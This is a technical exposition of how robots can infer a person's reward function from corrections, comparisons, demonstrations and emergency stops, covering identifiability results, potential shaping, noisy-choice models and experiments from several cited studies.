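The robot decides when to ask for a comparison, while the person usually decides when to correct, and the timing of a correction may be evidence about the reward. But a robot can also request corrections. In work by Fitzgerald and colleagues, the robot can show a path and ask the person to improve it. Before each query, it estimates whether it would learn most from a correction, a demonstration, a comparison or a yes-or-no judgement.

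The robot can also take effort into account. Fitzgerald and colleagues rate the effort of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a yes-or-no judgement at 5. They offer these numbers as an example and did not measure them. The robot divides the information it expects by the logarithm of the effort rating, so it will prefer a correction to a comparison if it expects only 18% more information from the correction, even though the correction's effort rating is 50% higher.

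They tested the method on four problems with a simulated teacher. When the robot ignored costs, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries of one problem, where demonstrations were not available, and then switched to comparisons. In the other three, it began with a demonstration and then asked almost entirely for comparisons. So corrections were useful while the robot knew little, but mainly as a substitute for demonstrations.

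Fixed estimates of human effort like these leave out a practical advantage of corrections. When a person pushes the robot, they correct its motion during a task they want done anyway, whereas answering a comparison takes time away from that task. But the person has to be within reach of the robot and able to move it.

### With unlimited feedback

Larian and colleagues studied how much a robot could learn from each kind of feedback if it received unlimited feedback in one environment, all consistent with the true reward. They proved that, under certain conditions, comparisons leave a smaller set of feasible reward functions than corrections, demonstrations or emergency stops do.

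In the proof for corrections, trajectories C and R begin in the same state, so the robot could also ask the person to compare them. Weights that satisfy every comparison must therefore satisfy every correction, which means the feasible set for comparisons lies inside the one for corrections.

Larian and colleagues show that the set of reward weights consistent with all comparisons is strictly smaller than the set consistent with all corrections. They take two trajectories from different start states, one better than the other under the true reward. A person can rank them in a comparison, but no correction turns one into the other. Some weights might therefore satisfy all the corrections and still rank this pair wrongly. The comparison removes those weights, which also reduces the volume of the set.

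This step needs an extra assumption, because the corrections from all the start states might together imply the ranking even though none of them compares the two trajectories directly. Larian and colleagues assume that the corrections don't imply it and that the weights with the wrong ranking fill a positive volume, which is very close to assuming the conclusion. The condition behind the result is more useful. There must be at least two start states, and some ranking across them that same-start pairs do not imply.

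With only one start state, every comparison is also a possible correction, so unlimited feedback of either kind leaves the same set of reward functions. This requires people to supply every possible improvement, including partial ones such as changing R to E. In the cup example, all six pairs leave 20% of the possible penalties. If the person always corrects the robot to C, 22% remain, the same as if they had demonstrated C.

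The difference between 20% and 22% also illustrates the result for demonstrations. A demonstration ranks the best trajectory above the others but doesn't rank the others against each other. Comparisons can provide those rankings, although they add little in this room.

Larian and colleagues' formula for corrections requires w·(Φ(C) − Φ(R)) ≥ 0 for all pairs with the same start, but omits the condition that C is better than R under the true reward. As written, it includes each pair in both orders, so every w·ΔΦ would have to equal zero. In the cup example, only all-zero weights would satisfy that. Since they define a correction elsewhere as an improvement, the omission looks like a slip in the notation, and the result holds once the condition is added.

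The formula for emergency stops has a similar gap, because it includes halting any trajectory at any time. The person who values delivery at 10 points would be happy with C, but under the formula they would halt it anyway, which would exclude their true weights. The formula should include only stops that improve on continuing. The robot must also be able to stand still, or the halted trajectory would not be among those it could show in a comparison.

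Under these conditions, comparisons can still reveal more than stops. A single stop reveals nothing about features that the halted trajectory lacks. Stops on other trajectories may provide some of this information, so Larian and colleagues have to assume that all the stops together leave at least one ranking undetermined.

### Comparing paths with different starts

Suppose the cup robot sometimes starts on the far side of the room, where the only way to the goal is a path F with four steps and one laptop cell. F has a true reward of −9. A person can't correct F, because there is no other path from that start. But if they say that D, worth −8, is better than F, the robot learns that −8 ≥ −4 − a, so a laptop cell is at least as bad as four steps. This reduces the share of penalties that are still possible from 20% to 12.5%.

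However, it isn't obvious what a person means when they compare paths with different starts. D is one point worse than the best path from its start, while F is the best path from its own. Someone who judges how well the robot did given its start might choose F. If the robot interprets this choice as a comparison of total rewards, it will infer that a is at most 4, which excludes the true value of 5.

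People may well judge a path by how far it falls short of the best achievable reward, rather than by its total reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people rate behaviour relative to their expectations. Corrections avoid this ambiguity when the original and corrected paths are complete, because both have the same start and so the same best achievable reward. The difference in their total reward then equals the difference in how far each falls short. The shared start limits what can be learned from corrections, but it also makes them easier to interpret.

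Many comparisons have this limitation too. Fitzgerald and colleagues always show the person two paths from the same start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the usual way to train a reward model for a language model is to compare two answers to the same prompt, which plays the role of the start state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves these preference probabilities unchanged. In theory, then, the limitation comes from the two options sharing a start, whether or not the person made one of them.

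*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds for comparing answers to different prompts. Such pairs differ more in quality on average, so people should label them more accurately. But the argument assumes that people judge both answers on a common scale, and whether they do is uncertain in the choice between D and F.

### Up to twenty pieces of feedback

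Because robots receive only limited feedback, Larian and colleagues also tested small amounts of it. They used one small gridworld with two features, white cells and grey cells, and gave the robot between 1 and 20 randomly drawn pieces of feedback, all of one kind. For each kind and amount, they drew 100 random samples and measured the fraction of weight vectors of length at most 1 that remained feasible.

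Demonstrations left the smallest set at every amount of feedback, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A single demonstration reduced the set to a thin wedge. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first but came close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops still left wide wedges after 20 queries.

A demonstration narrows down the weights more at first because it implies many inequalities, while each of the other types of feedback gives only one. How quickly the others catch up depends on how varied their inequalities are. With two features, each inequality cuts the disk of possible weights along a line through the centre. If the lines pointed in uniformly random directions, an average of 1/(n + 1) of the disk would remain after n cuts, which is half after one cut and about 5% after 20. But if no line came within 45 degrees of the true weights, at least a quarter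 of the disk would remain however many cuts the robot made. Larian and colleagues say corrections and stops make slow progress because their inequalities keep cutting the disk in similar directions.

With unlimited feedback in the same gridworld, the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations fall behind because they never rank two suboptimal trajectories, so more of them eventually add nothing. The experiment did not run long enough to show this, as demonstrations were still ahead at 20 queries.

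Counting queries favours demonstrations because each takes more effort than a comparison. But Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned a demonstration only twice the effort of a comparison, and in this gridworld it took about 15 comparisons to come close to what demonstrations achieved. One environment with two features is not enough to establish how many comparisons a demonstration is worth in general.

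### Randomly drawn corrections and chosen ones

The corrections in this experiment were random, while a real person responds to what the robot is doing. This could make real corrections more informative. In the cup example, if each of the six pairs is equally likely, an average of 69% of the possible penalties remain after one random pair. But only 25% remain when the person changes D to C in response to a guess of 4 for both penalties.

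But the advantage depends on the robot's guess. If the robot starts by ignoring the laptop, it plans R, and the correction to C leaves 75% of the possible weights, slightly more than a random pair does. A crude mistake is easy to notice, but correcting it mostly excludes weights that were far from the truth. Random corrections are therefore most likely to understate how much real corrections reveal when the robot's guess lies near the middle of the remaining possibilities, as it does in the cutting method of Jin and colleagues.

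In another experiment, Larian and colleagues used gridworlds with lava and four features, and tested the learned rewards on unseen layouts. When they drew feedback at random, stops led to lower regret than comparisons, although stops are the weakest kind of feedback in theory. The stops were concentrated just before the robot entered the lava, which was the most important feature, while random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they crossed. Larian and colleagues also suggest that corrections benefited from steering the robot towards the goal. When feedback is limited, whether it concerns the right feature can matter more than how much that kind of feedback could eventually reveal.

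These experiments involved no human participants. Zhang and Dragan's participants were fairly good at choosing where to intervene, so people's corrections may well be better than random ones. But people may also repeat the same correction, which would add no new inequalities.

### Training on thousands of simulated corrections

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments: six with simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one with a robot arm and three with driving. The kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that gave a reward to a cluster of similar situations, and comparisons between two such clusters. All but the two cluster-based kinds concerned stretches of behaviour up to 50 steps long. For each kind, they trained a neural network to predict the reward from about 10,000 pieces of feedback, then trained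 agents to maximise the predicted reward.

The experiment simulated a correction by returning the simulator to the state where a stretch of behaviour began and letting four expert policies continue from there. The best result became the correction if it earned more reward than the original. The network used the same formula to learn from corrections as from comparisons, so the experiment is a good test of whether it matters how the pairs arise.

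In the walking, running and swimming environments, the rewards learned from most kinds of feedback correlated strongly with the true reward, but those learned from corrections and demonstrations did so less strongly. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the experts, whose policies shaped these two kinds of feedback, while the other kinds came directly from the true reward. If the preferred behaviour always comes from an expert, a network may learn to recognise experts instead of learning what makes their behaviour good.

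The experts were also imperfect. In one walking task, the four scored between about 3,700 and 5,900. An expert could improve on the original behaviour and still be far from the best possible. This is realistic for a human corrector, but it makes it hard to separate the effect of corrections from the effect of these particular experts.

A lower correlation did not always lead to worse behaviour. Agents trained on several kinds of feedback performed competitively, and in three environments some matched the experts. In the humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned reward correlated poorly with the true reward, particularly when they learned from demonstrations. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best, but Metz and colleagues note that they would be hard to collect from real people.

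Comparisons held up relatively well when Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback. The researchers also added errors to the feedback, making them more likely for pairs with similar rewards. Surprisingly, moderate amounts of error sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors stopped the network from giving too much weight to tiny differences. If so, a robot that learns from corrections might do better if it treats small improvements as weak evidence.

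### Combining several kinds

Since the kinds of feedback have different strengths, a robot might learn most from a mixture. Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards learned from all six kinds. In one running task the average did as well as the best single kind, but in a walking task it did no better than the typical single kind. In an earlier pilot on the running task, every mixture of two kinds that left out corrections did better than either kind alone, and mixtures of three also improved when they left out corrections. The pilot used feedback on single steps, which may especially understate the value of corrections, because much of that value lies in how a change affects the rest of the path.

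Mehta and Losey simulated 15 people who taught a robot arm to carry a cup close to a table or away from a laptop, with six pieces of feedback in total. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than six pieces of any one kind or an even split between any two. Of the three kinds used alone, corrections worked best. Three corrections and three comparisons did worse than six corrections, so mixing kinds of feedback did not always help.

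Mehta and Losey attribute the success of corrections to their timing. The robot updated its reward after each correction, so the next correction addressed whatever was still wrong, while the demonstrations all came before the first update. In Metz and colleagues' experiment, all the corrections came from a fixed set of earlier behaviour, which removes this advantage. This may explain much of the disagreement, although the tasks and amounts of feedback were also very different.

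The order in which a robot collects different kinds of feedback matters too. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons were better later. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that a robot learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations before choosing its comparisons as it would in the reverse order. The robot can tailor a comparison to what it still needs to know, but not a demonstration. Corrections fall between the two, because the person tailors them to the robot's current path. Mehta and Losey collect demonstrations first by default, then corrections, then comparisons.

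The study with 15 people is weaker evidence for mixing kinds of feedback than the simulation, because the robots differed in their learning algorithms as well as in the feedback they received. Two of the rival methods got six demonstrations, and the third got two demonstrations and four comparisons. Participants could have corrected the robots that used the first two methods, but after two demonstrations these robots were still so far from the intended motion that people chose to keep demonstrating. In a survey, participants said the robot with mixed feedback had learned the task better than the others. They did not find it significantly easier to teach, or significantly prefer giving several kinds of feedback.

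Neither corrections nor comparisons help much if the robot cannot represent what the person cares about. In one simulation by Mehta and Losey, a robot with a fixed list of features lacked one that mattered. It performed worse as it received more comparisons because it interpreted every answer using only the features it had. Mehta and Losey also gave robots a demonstration followed by 19 corrections. When all the features were known, a neural network with no fixed list did no better than the additive update, and did worse on one of three tasks. When one feature was missing, the network had lower regret than the additive update on two of the three.

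## What must be assumed for corrections to determine the reward

The reward is identifiable if a robot with all the right features could work it out from unlimited corrections, none of them mistaken. Whether it is identifiable depends on what the robot needs the reward for.

- The exact reward, with every number right, is necessary if the robot has to weigh what it learned against something else, such as the cost of electricity.
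- To behave well in the room where the person corrected it, the robot only needs a reward with the same best paths in that room.
- To behave well in new rooms, it needs a reward with the same best paths there too.

In the cup example, the penalty for a step is fixed at 1, and the person's penalties are 5 for a laptop cell and 1 for a rug cell. A robot that estimates the laptop penalty as 3 has the wrong reward but still chooses C. In a room where the robot must either cross one laptop cell or take four extra steps, it would cross the laptop, though the person would want the detour.

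*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for whether feedback is sufficient for a purpose. It is sufficient if every reward function that would produce the same feedback serves that purpose as well as the true one. For corrections, we therefore need to know which reward functions would produce the same corrections, and when the differences between them matter.

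### The scale of the reward

Noiseless corrections can't determine the scale of the reward, because any positive multiple of w satisfies the same inequalities as w. A robot that acts only on the learned reward doesn't need the scale.

The scale of the weights matters once the robot adds another reward. Suppose its owner tells it that delivering the cup is worth 10 points and doing nothing is worth 0. With the true weights, C is worth −7, so delivering the cup along C gains 3 points. With doubled weights, C is worth −14, so the robot leaves the cup where it is.

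A known reward can also reveal the scale. Suppose C is 12 points better than R, the robot earns a bonus of k points for following R, and the person takes this bonus into account. The person will change R to C if k is below 12 and leave R alone if k is above 12, so the robot can find the difference by varying k. The known term for reaching the goal served a similar purpose in the cutting method of Jin and colleagues.

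Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a robot that can choose its own tasks can learn the reward of every state. Each state has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, to which the robot adds a known reward of its choice. In every state, one action keeps the robot there forever and the other moves it to a reference state worth zero. If the person chooses to stay, the sum of the known and unknown rewards is at least zero, and if they choose to leave, it is at most zero. The robot then sets the next known reward so that the person's next choice halves the range of possible unknown rewards, and it does this for all states at once. Seven demonstrations of a full policy are enough to find every state's reward to within 0.01. But few robots can rearrange the world like this, and the person has to add the known reward to their own preferences without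 error.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Ψ(s), called its potential, and adds γΨ(next state) − Ψ(state) to the reward for every step. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms come to

(γΨ(s₁) − Ψ(s₀)) + γ(γΨ(s₂) − Ψ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΨ(sₙ) − Ψ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΨ(sₙ) − Ψ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. Now take a corrected path C with m steps and an original path R with n steps. Both begin at s₀, so Ψ(s₀) cancels, and shaping changes the difference in reward between C and R by

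γᵐΨ(end of C) − γⁿΨ(end of R).

This difference is zero if the paths end in the same state and there is no discounting. It is also zero if the end states have zero potential, which is the usual convention for states that end an episode. If neither path ends, γᵐ and γⁿ shrink to zero, and so does the difference.

For example, suppose each laptop cell has a potential of 10, every other cell has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The robot now gains 10 points when it moves onto the laptop and loses 10 when it moves off. R is still worth −19, and no correction among the four paths could reveal the change. An engineer inspecting the reward table might conclude that the robot would try to reach laptops, though its behaviour would be the same as before.

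If the end terms don't cancel, corrections can reveal the shaping. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of k at the goal, the difference between C and R changes by (0.9⁶ − 0.9⁴)k, or about −0.12k, because C arrives two steps later. This change could also alter which path is best. Corrections fail to reveal shaping only when it never affects a choice between two paths from the same start, so the shaping they leave undetermined is harmless in the room where the person gave the corrections.

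Comparing paths from different starts can detect some of this harmless shaping. Path D is worth −8 from the usual start, and path F is worth −9 from the far side of the room. If the far start has a potential of −3 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping raises F to −9 + 3 = −6, which makes it appear better than D. A person who says D is better rules this reward out. But the robot doesn't choose where it starts, so the answer doesn't change its best path from either place. Some of the advantage that Larian and colleagues proved for comparisons therefore has no practical use in the same room. It becomes useful when the robot has only a few features, because comparing D with F then also narrows the range of possible laptop penalties, and the laptop penalty applies in other rooms.

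Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless in a discounted task that never ends, where it is equivalent to shaping with the same potential everywhere. In the cup task, which does end, adding 2 points per step would make R worth −11, C worth 5 and D worth 8, so the robot would take the longest route. Many theorems identify a reward "up to a constant", which is good enough only if the robot can't collect the constant more often by taking longer.

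A reward defined by a short list of features usually can't include shaping. For example, a weighted sum of the number of steps, laptop cells and rug cells can't reward moving onto a laptop and penalise moving off it. The ambiguity is mainly a problem for robots that store a separate reward for each state and action, or that use a neural network flexible enough to represent such rewards.

### Features that never vary

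Corrections cannot determine a feature's weight if its sum is the same for every trajectory. Suppose someone rolls up the rug before the robot begins. The feature sums are then (4, 3, 0) for R, (6, 0, 0) for C, (8, 0, 0) for D and (4, 2, 0) for E. Every feature difference has a zero in third place, so the rug weight could be anything, however many corrections the person gives.

Even if a feature varies between paths, corrections can't determine its weight separately if it always varies together with another feature. In the earlier room where every laptop sits on a rug of its own size, corrections give evidence only about the sum of the two weights. In general, if some vector v satisfies v·ΔΦ = 0 for every pair of paths in the room, the robot can add any multiple of v to its weights without violating any constraint.

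Larian and colleagues state this as a theorem about two environments that share the same features and the same true weights, w*. The span of an environment is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding its feature differences. If the second environment has a feature difference outside the span of the first, then some weights satisfy every constraint the first environment could supply but violate a constraint from the second.

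The proof constructs such weights.

1. Let z be a feature difference from the second environment that lies outside the span of the first. Subtract from z its projection onto that span. The remainder, u, is not zero, and u·ΔΦ = 0 for every feature difference in the first environment.
2. Since u·z = ‖u‖², which is positive, u is not perpendicular to every feature difference in the second environment. Choose a pair of paths there with u·ΔΦ′ ≠ 0, and put the better path first, so that w*·ΔΦ′ ≥ 0. If u·ΔΦ′ is positive, replace u by −u to make it negative.
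3. Consider the weights w* + εu, for a positive number ε. In the first environment they give every pair of paths the same difference in reward as w* does, so they satisfy all its constraints. In the second, the difference for the chosen pair is w*·ΔΦ′ − ε|u·ΔΦ′|, which is negative once ε is larger than w*·ΔΦ′ / |u·ΔΦ′|.

Suppose the first environment is the room with the rug rolled up, and the second is the same room with the rug back in place. Changing D to C in the second room gives z = (−2, 0, 1). The first room's span contains every vector with a zero in third place, so subtracting z's projection onto that span leaves (0, 0, 1). The true weights make C better than D by 1 point, so u must point the opposite way, (0, 0, −1), and any ε above 1 reverses the preference. With ε = 2, the new weights are (−1, −5, −3). These are the weights of the second person from earlier, who dislikes rugs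 more and prefers D to C. Even unlimited corrections in the first room could not distinguish the two people.

The theorem covers only directions in which a room provides no evidence at all. A room can provide evidence in every direction and still leave a lot undecided. With the rug in place, the differences (2, −3, 1), (4, −3, 0) and (0, −1, 1) are linearly independent, so they span the whole space. But each comparison between two paths gives only an inequality, and all six comparisons together still leave 20% of the possible penalties. To narrow the rug penalty further, the robot would need a room with a closer trade-off, such as ten rug cells against eleven extra steps.

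Larian and colleagues' illustrative experiment seems to be about this second problem. They drew 200 small grids with white and grey cells and worked out which weights fitted all the optimal demonstrations in each. Some grids left only a thin wedge of weights, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region. Most of these grids probably let the robot vary the time it spent on each colour. If so, the grids differ in where their inequalities fall but not in their span.

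Features that hardly vary also make the reward hard to determine. Amin and colleagues study a robot that must stay in one environment but can choose which known rewards to add. Their bound on the error in the learned reward is inversely proportional to a measure of how much the feature sums vary in the direction where they vary least, so it gives no guarantee when that measure is zero.

### Choosing rooms to teach in

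Larian and colleagues propose an algorithm that a teacher who knows the true reward can use to choose from a collection of training environments when no single one is enough. It first lists every distinct feature difference that any available piece of feedback could produce. Then it repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most differences not yet covered, until all of them are covered. Finally, it chooses feedback within the selected environments by the same greedy rule.

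They tested it on 50 six-by-six grids and on 50 grids with lava, where the four features were distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava, and each step taken. They held out 20% of each set for testing. They repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds and compared the algorithm with a teacher who drew the same amount of feedback at random from all the training environments. The table shows the average number of environments each teacher used.

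| Feedback | Plain grids, greedy | Plain grids, random | Lava grids, greedy | Lava grids, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

On the plain grids, robots taught by the greedy teacher had zero regret in held-out environments with every kind of feedback, while randomly taught robots had substantially more. Across all 50 lava grids, greedy teaching led to a mean regret of zero for corrections, comparisons and demonstrations, and 0.188 for stops. So about seven well-chosen environments were enough for corrections to produce a reward that worked in environments the robot had never seen.

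Larian and colleagues conclude that choosing the right environments is critical. Their experiment doesn't isolate that choice, because the greedy teacher also chose better feedback within each environment. For corrections on the lava grids, the two teachers used almost the same number of environments, so the difference in regret must come from which environments and corrections they used. The greedy teacher also covered every feature difference on the list, which is guaranteed because the algorithm doesn't stop until it has.

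A real person couldn't follow this algorithm, because it requires the numerical values of the true weights, and anyone who had those could give them to the robot directly. The results are better read as showing how much good teaching could achieve. They also give engineers a reason to collect corrections in several rooms before collecting many in one.

### Why noise can help

So far, each correction has shown only which of two paths is better. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, how often they choose each path can also show how much better one is. In the noisy-choice model with β = 0.1, a person choosing between R and C picks C 77% of the time. The log odds, ln(77/23) ≈ 1.2, equal β w·ΔΦ in this model, so a robot that knows β can divide by 0.1 to find that w·ΔΦ is about 12. A person who never made mistakes would pick C every time, which would show only that w·ΔΦ is positive.

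Suppose the robot also finds that the person picks D over R 75% of the time and E over R 60% of the time. The log-odds are 1.1 and 0.4, so D is 11 points better than R and E is 4 points better. Writing w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights on steps, laptop cells and rug cells, the robot has three equations:

2w₁ − 3w₂ + w₃ = 12,
4w₁ − 3w₂ = 11,
−w₂ + w₃ = 4.

The only solution is (−1, −5, −1), the person's true weights. Without noise, the same three choices would still allow 49% of the possible penalties. Solving the equations requires feature differences that span every direction. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual condition for identifying a linear reward in the Bradley–Terry model, the noisy-choice model with two options.

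If the robot doesn't know β, it again can't determine the scale of the weights, because a person with weights w and β = 0.1 makes exactly the same choices as one with weights w/2 and β = 0.2. It can still learn the signs of the weights and their ratios, such as that a laptop cell is five times as bad as a step. With a linear reward, these determine the best path in every environment with the same features, so the robot can behave well in new rooms without knowing the exact reward.

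The method needs a lot of data. After 100 choices between R and C, the estimate of 12 points has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and reducing that to half a point takes more than 2,000 choices. The person also has to make the right number of mistakes. With β = 1, they would choose R over C only about once in 163,000 times, so the robot would see only Cs and learn only that the difference is large. Choices between paths of similar value, such as C and D, are then much more useful.

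Corrections make the frequencies harder to measure, because the robot would have to keep proposing R and count how often the person changed it to C, which would be tedious for the person. In practice, the robot can fit one set of weights to many different corrections instead. The effort of making a correction can also distort the estimate. If changing R to C takes effort worth 4 points to the person, the log-odds fall from 1.2 to 0.8, and a robot that ignores effort will infer that C is 8 points better rather than 12.

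Skalse and colleagues point out that the argument also depends on the exact form of the noise in the person's choices. If a person mistakenly picks the worse option 23% of the time, however much worse it is, we can't infer the size of the difference in reward from the fact that they pick the better one 77% of the time. The noisy-choice model assumes that mistakes become rarer as this difference grows, according to a precise formula.

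### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out what a robot could not determine about the reward even from unlimited data of several kinds. They allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and don't restrict it to a few features. For the noisy cases, they assume β is known.

| What the robot observes | What it cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between any two pieces of trajectory | Rewards for impossible transitions |
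| Noisy choices between whole trajectories from the start states | Shaping with equal potential at all the starts, and rewards for transitions the robot can never reach |
| Noiseless choices between whole trajectories | All of that, the scale, and possibly more |
| Noiseless choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The same shaping, unreachable transitions and the scale, but nothing else |
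| A noisy person's policy | Any shaping, and how the reward divides among the possible next states |
| All the optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

In the table too, a person who makes mistakes provides more information than one who doesn't.

Gambles are another way to learn the relative sizes of rewards. In the earlier gamble, a lucky arrival is worth 10, a safe one 5 and a failure 0. Someone who never errs will prefer the risky route if its chance of success is above one half, and the safe route if it is below. If the robot finds this switching point, it learns that a lucky arrival is worth exactly twice as much as a safe one. Corrections to plans with uncertain outcomes are choices between gambles, so they can reveal these ratios even if the person makes no errors.

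The table does not cover corrections, but one of the theorems makes them easy to add. If the robot knows how often a noisy person would change any path into any other with the same start, it can work out every path's total reward up to an unknown constant for each start state. Skalse and colleagues prove that the exact totals determine the reward except for unreachable transitions and shaping with zero potential at the start states. An unknown constant at a start state has the same effect as an unknown potential there. Noisy corrections therefore cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, even when the potential varies between start states. This ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same.

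The division of reward among next states can also matter when the robot moves to an environment with different transition probabilities. Suppose a risky route is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With a 40% chance of success, it is worth 4 on average, the same as if both outcomes were worth 4. A person who judges plans by their averages would give the same corrections under either reward function. If the chance of success rises to 90%, the true average becomes 9, and the person would prefer the risky route to a safe one worth 5. A robot that learned a reward of 4 for both outcomes would still expect 4 and take the safe route. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data leave this division undetermined, the average learned reward can be wrong by any amount for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. Corrections to finished paths avoid the problem because the person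 has seen which outcome occurred.

### Separating immediate rewards from later ones

If someone keeps steering a robot through a particular door, they may like the door or what lies behind it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much this leaves open when the robot knows a noisy person's entire policy. They study discounted tasks that never end, with a separate reward r(s, a) for every state and action. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and makes v(s) the value of each state:

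r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 100 are the values v(s), which the robot can choose freely.

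The terms in v are potential shaping with Ψ = −v, averaged over the next state, so they depend on the transition probabilities. If the same door leads somewhere else in a second environment, a term that didn't affect the person's expected behaviour in the first will usually change it in the second. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies from two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. The policies of two people with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough, since the less patient person cares less about what lies behind the door.

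Two environments are not "sufficiently different" to identify the reward if shaping the same reward with one potential in the first and a different potential in the second can produce identical results, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and separately treats one environment with two discount factors. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

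A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. If the reward stays the same over time, a person's choices near the deadline depend less on the future than their earlier choices in the same state. Cao and colleagues consider deterministic transitions where the robot can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within d moves. They prove that the person's policy over d + 1 steps then determines the reward up to a constant, provided the robot knows the reward for the final state.

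Economists who infer preferences from people's decisions have a different solution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that they assume the reward of one action in each state. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, for example, the cost of a new engine is known. If the known reward is zero for the action a₀, the equation above becomes

v(s) = −(1/β) log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′).

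Each state has one such equation and one unknown value, and with γ below 1 the equations have a single solution. The robot can then calculate every other reward. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can represent. But the assumption matters for a robot that will change environments. If standing still is not really worth zero, the learned reward will differ from the true one by a shaping term that fits only the original transition probabilities.

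All these results require far more data than a few pushes provide, because the robot must see the person choose many times in every state to estimate a policy. But noisy corrections leave the same shaping ambiguity as a noisy policy, so a second environment should help resolve it for the same reason.

### Few mistakes without the right reward

A robot may not need to identify the reward to serve a person well across many tasks. Amin and colleagues consider a person who faces a series of tasks with the same preferences throughout. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person steps in only if the policy is more than ε worse than the best one. The robot keeps an ellipsoid of possible reward weights and plans using the weights at its centre. After each intervention, it cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid.

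With d unknown weights between −1 and 1, and features scaled so that no feature vector has absolute values adding up to more than 1, the person has to step in at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

times. For three weights and ε = 0.1, this is about 100. The limit holds for any sequence of tasks, even if an opponent chooses them to cause as many mistakes as possible. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than a number proportional to d ln(1/ε).

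The person in this theorem demonstrates the best policy, but the proof only requires that policy to beat the robot's by more than ε. The same limit therefore applies to corrections that each gain more than ε, even if they don't produce the best path. Like the regret bound of Shivaswamy and Joachims, the theorem limits how much the robot gets wrong without requiring its weights to approach the true ones. If every task takes place in the bare room, the robot won't learn about rugs, but it doesn't need to. If a rug later appears, the robot may make a mistake, which counts towards the limit. If no possible task could cause another mistake, the robot's weights must be within ε of the true ones.

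Amin and colleagues also consider a person who sees only one run of the robot's policy and provides one run in return. The person continues from the state where the robot made its mistake, because someone who started again might never reach that state. The person's run is in effect a correction. When outcomes depend on chance, the robot must average over many interventions before each cut, and the limit grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

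This is the most encouraging result for a household robot, where a limited number of mistakes is acceptable as long as someone is there to correct them. It is less reassuring if the first mistake in a new room could be dangerous.

### The assumptions and what fails without them

All these theorems assume that people choose in the way the robot's model describes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour may depart from the standard models of a demonstrator before the robot's conclusions become wrong. They expect some error in any realistic model, since people discount the future differently from the usual formula and are often sensitive to risk. Their analysis concerns whole policies, so it doesn't directly show how much error is tolerable when learning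 from corrections.

Not every purpose needs every assumption in the table.

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Each correction improves on the path it replaces | A single false inequality can exclude the true weights for good |
| The robot has the right grounding and choice set | It compares paths the person never compared, and may become certain of a false preference |
| The features include everything the person cares about | The robot attributes corrections to the features it does have |
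| The person's weights are the same in every environment | Inequalities from different rooms may contradict each other or exclude the weights that apply in the next room |
| The feature differences from all the rooms together span every direction that matters later | Some weights or combinations of weights remain completely free, and the robot may fail in a new room |
| The corrections include close trade-offs, or their frequencies reveal sizes | The robot knows the order of some paths but not the ratios between weights, even if the feature differences span every direction |
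| The noise has the form the robot assumes, if it learns from frequencies | It gets the ratios wrong, and more data makes it more confident in them |
| The robot knows β or some other reward on the same scale | It can't weigh the learned reward against anything else, though its best paths are unaffected |
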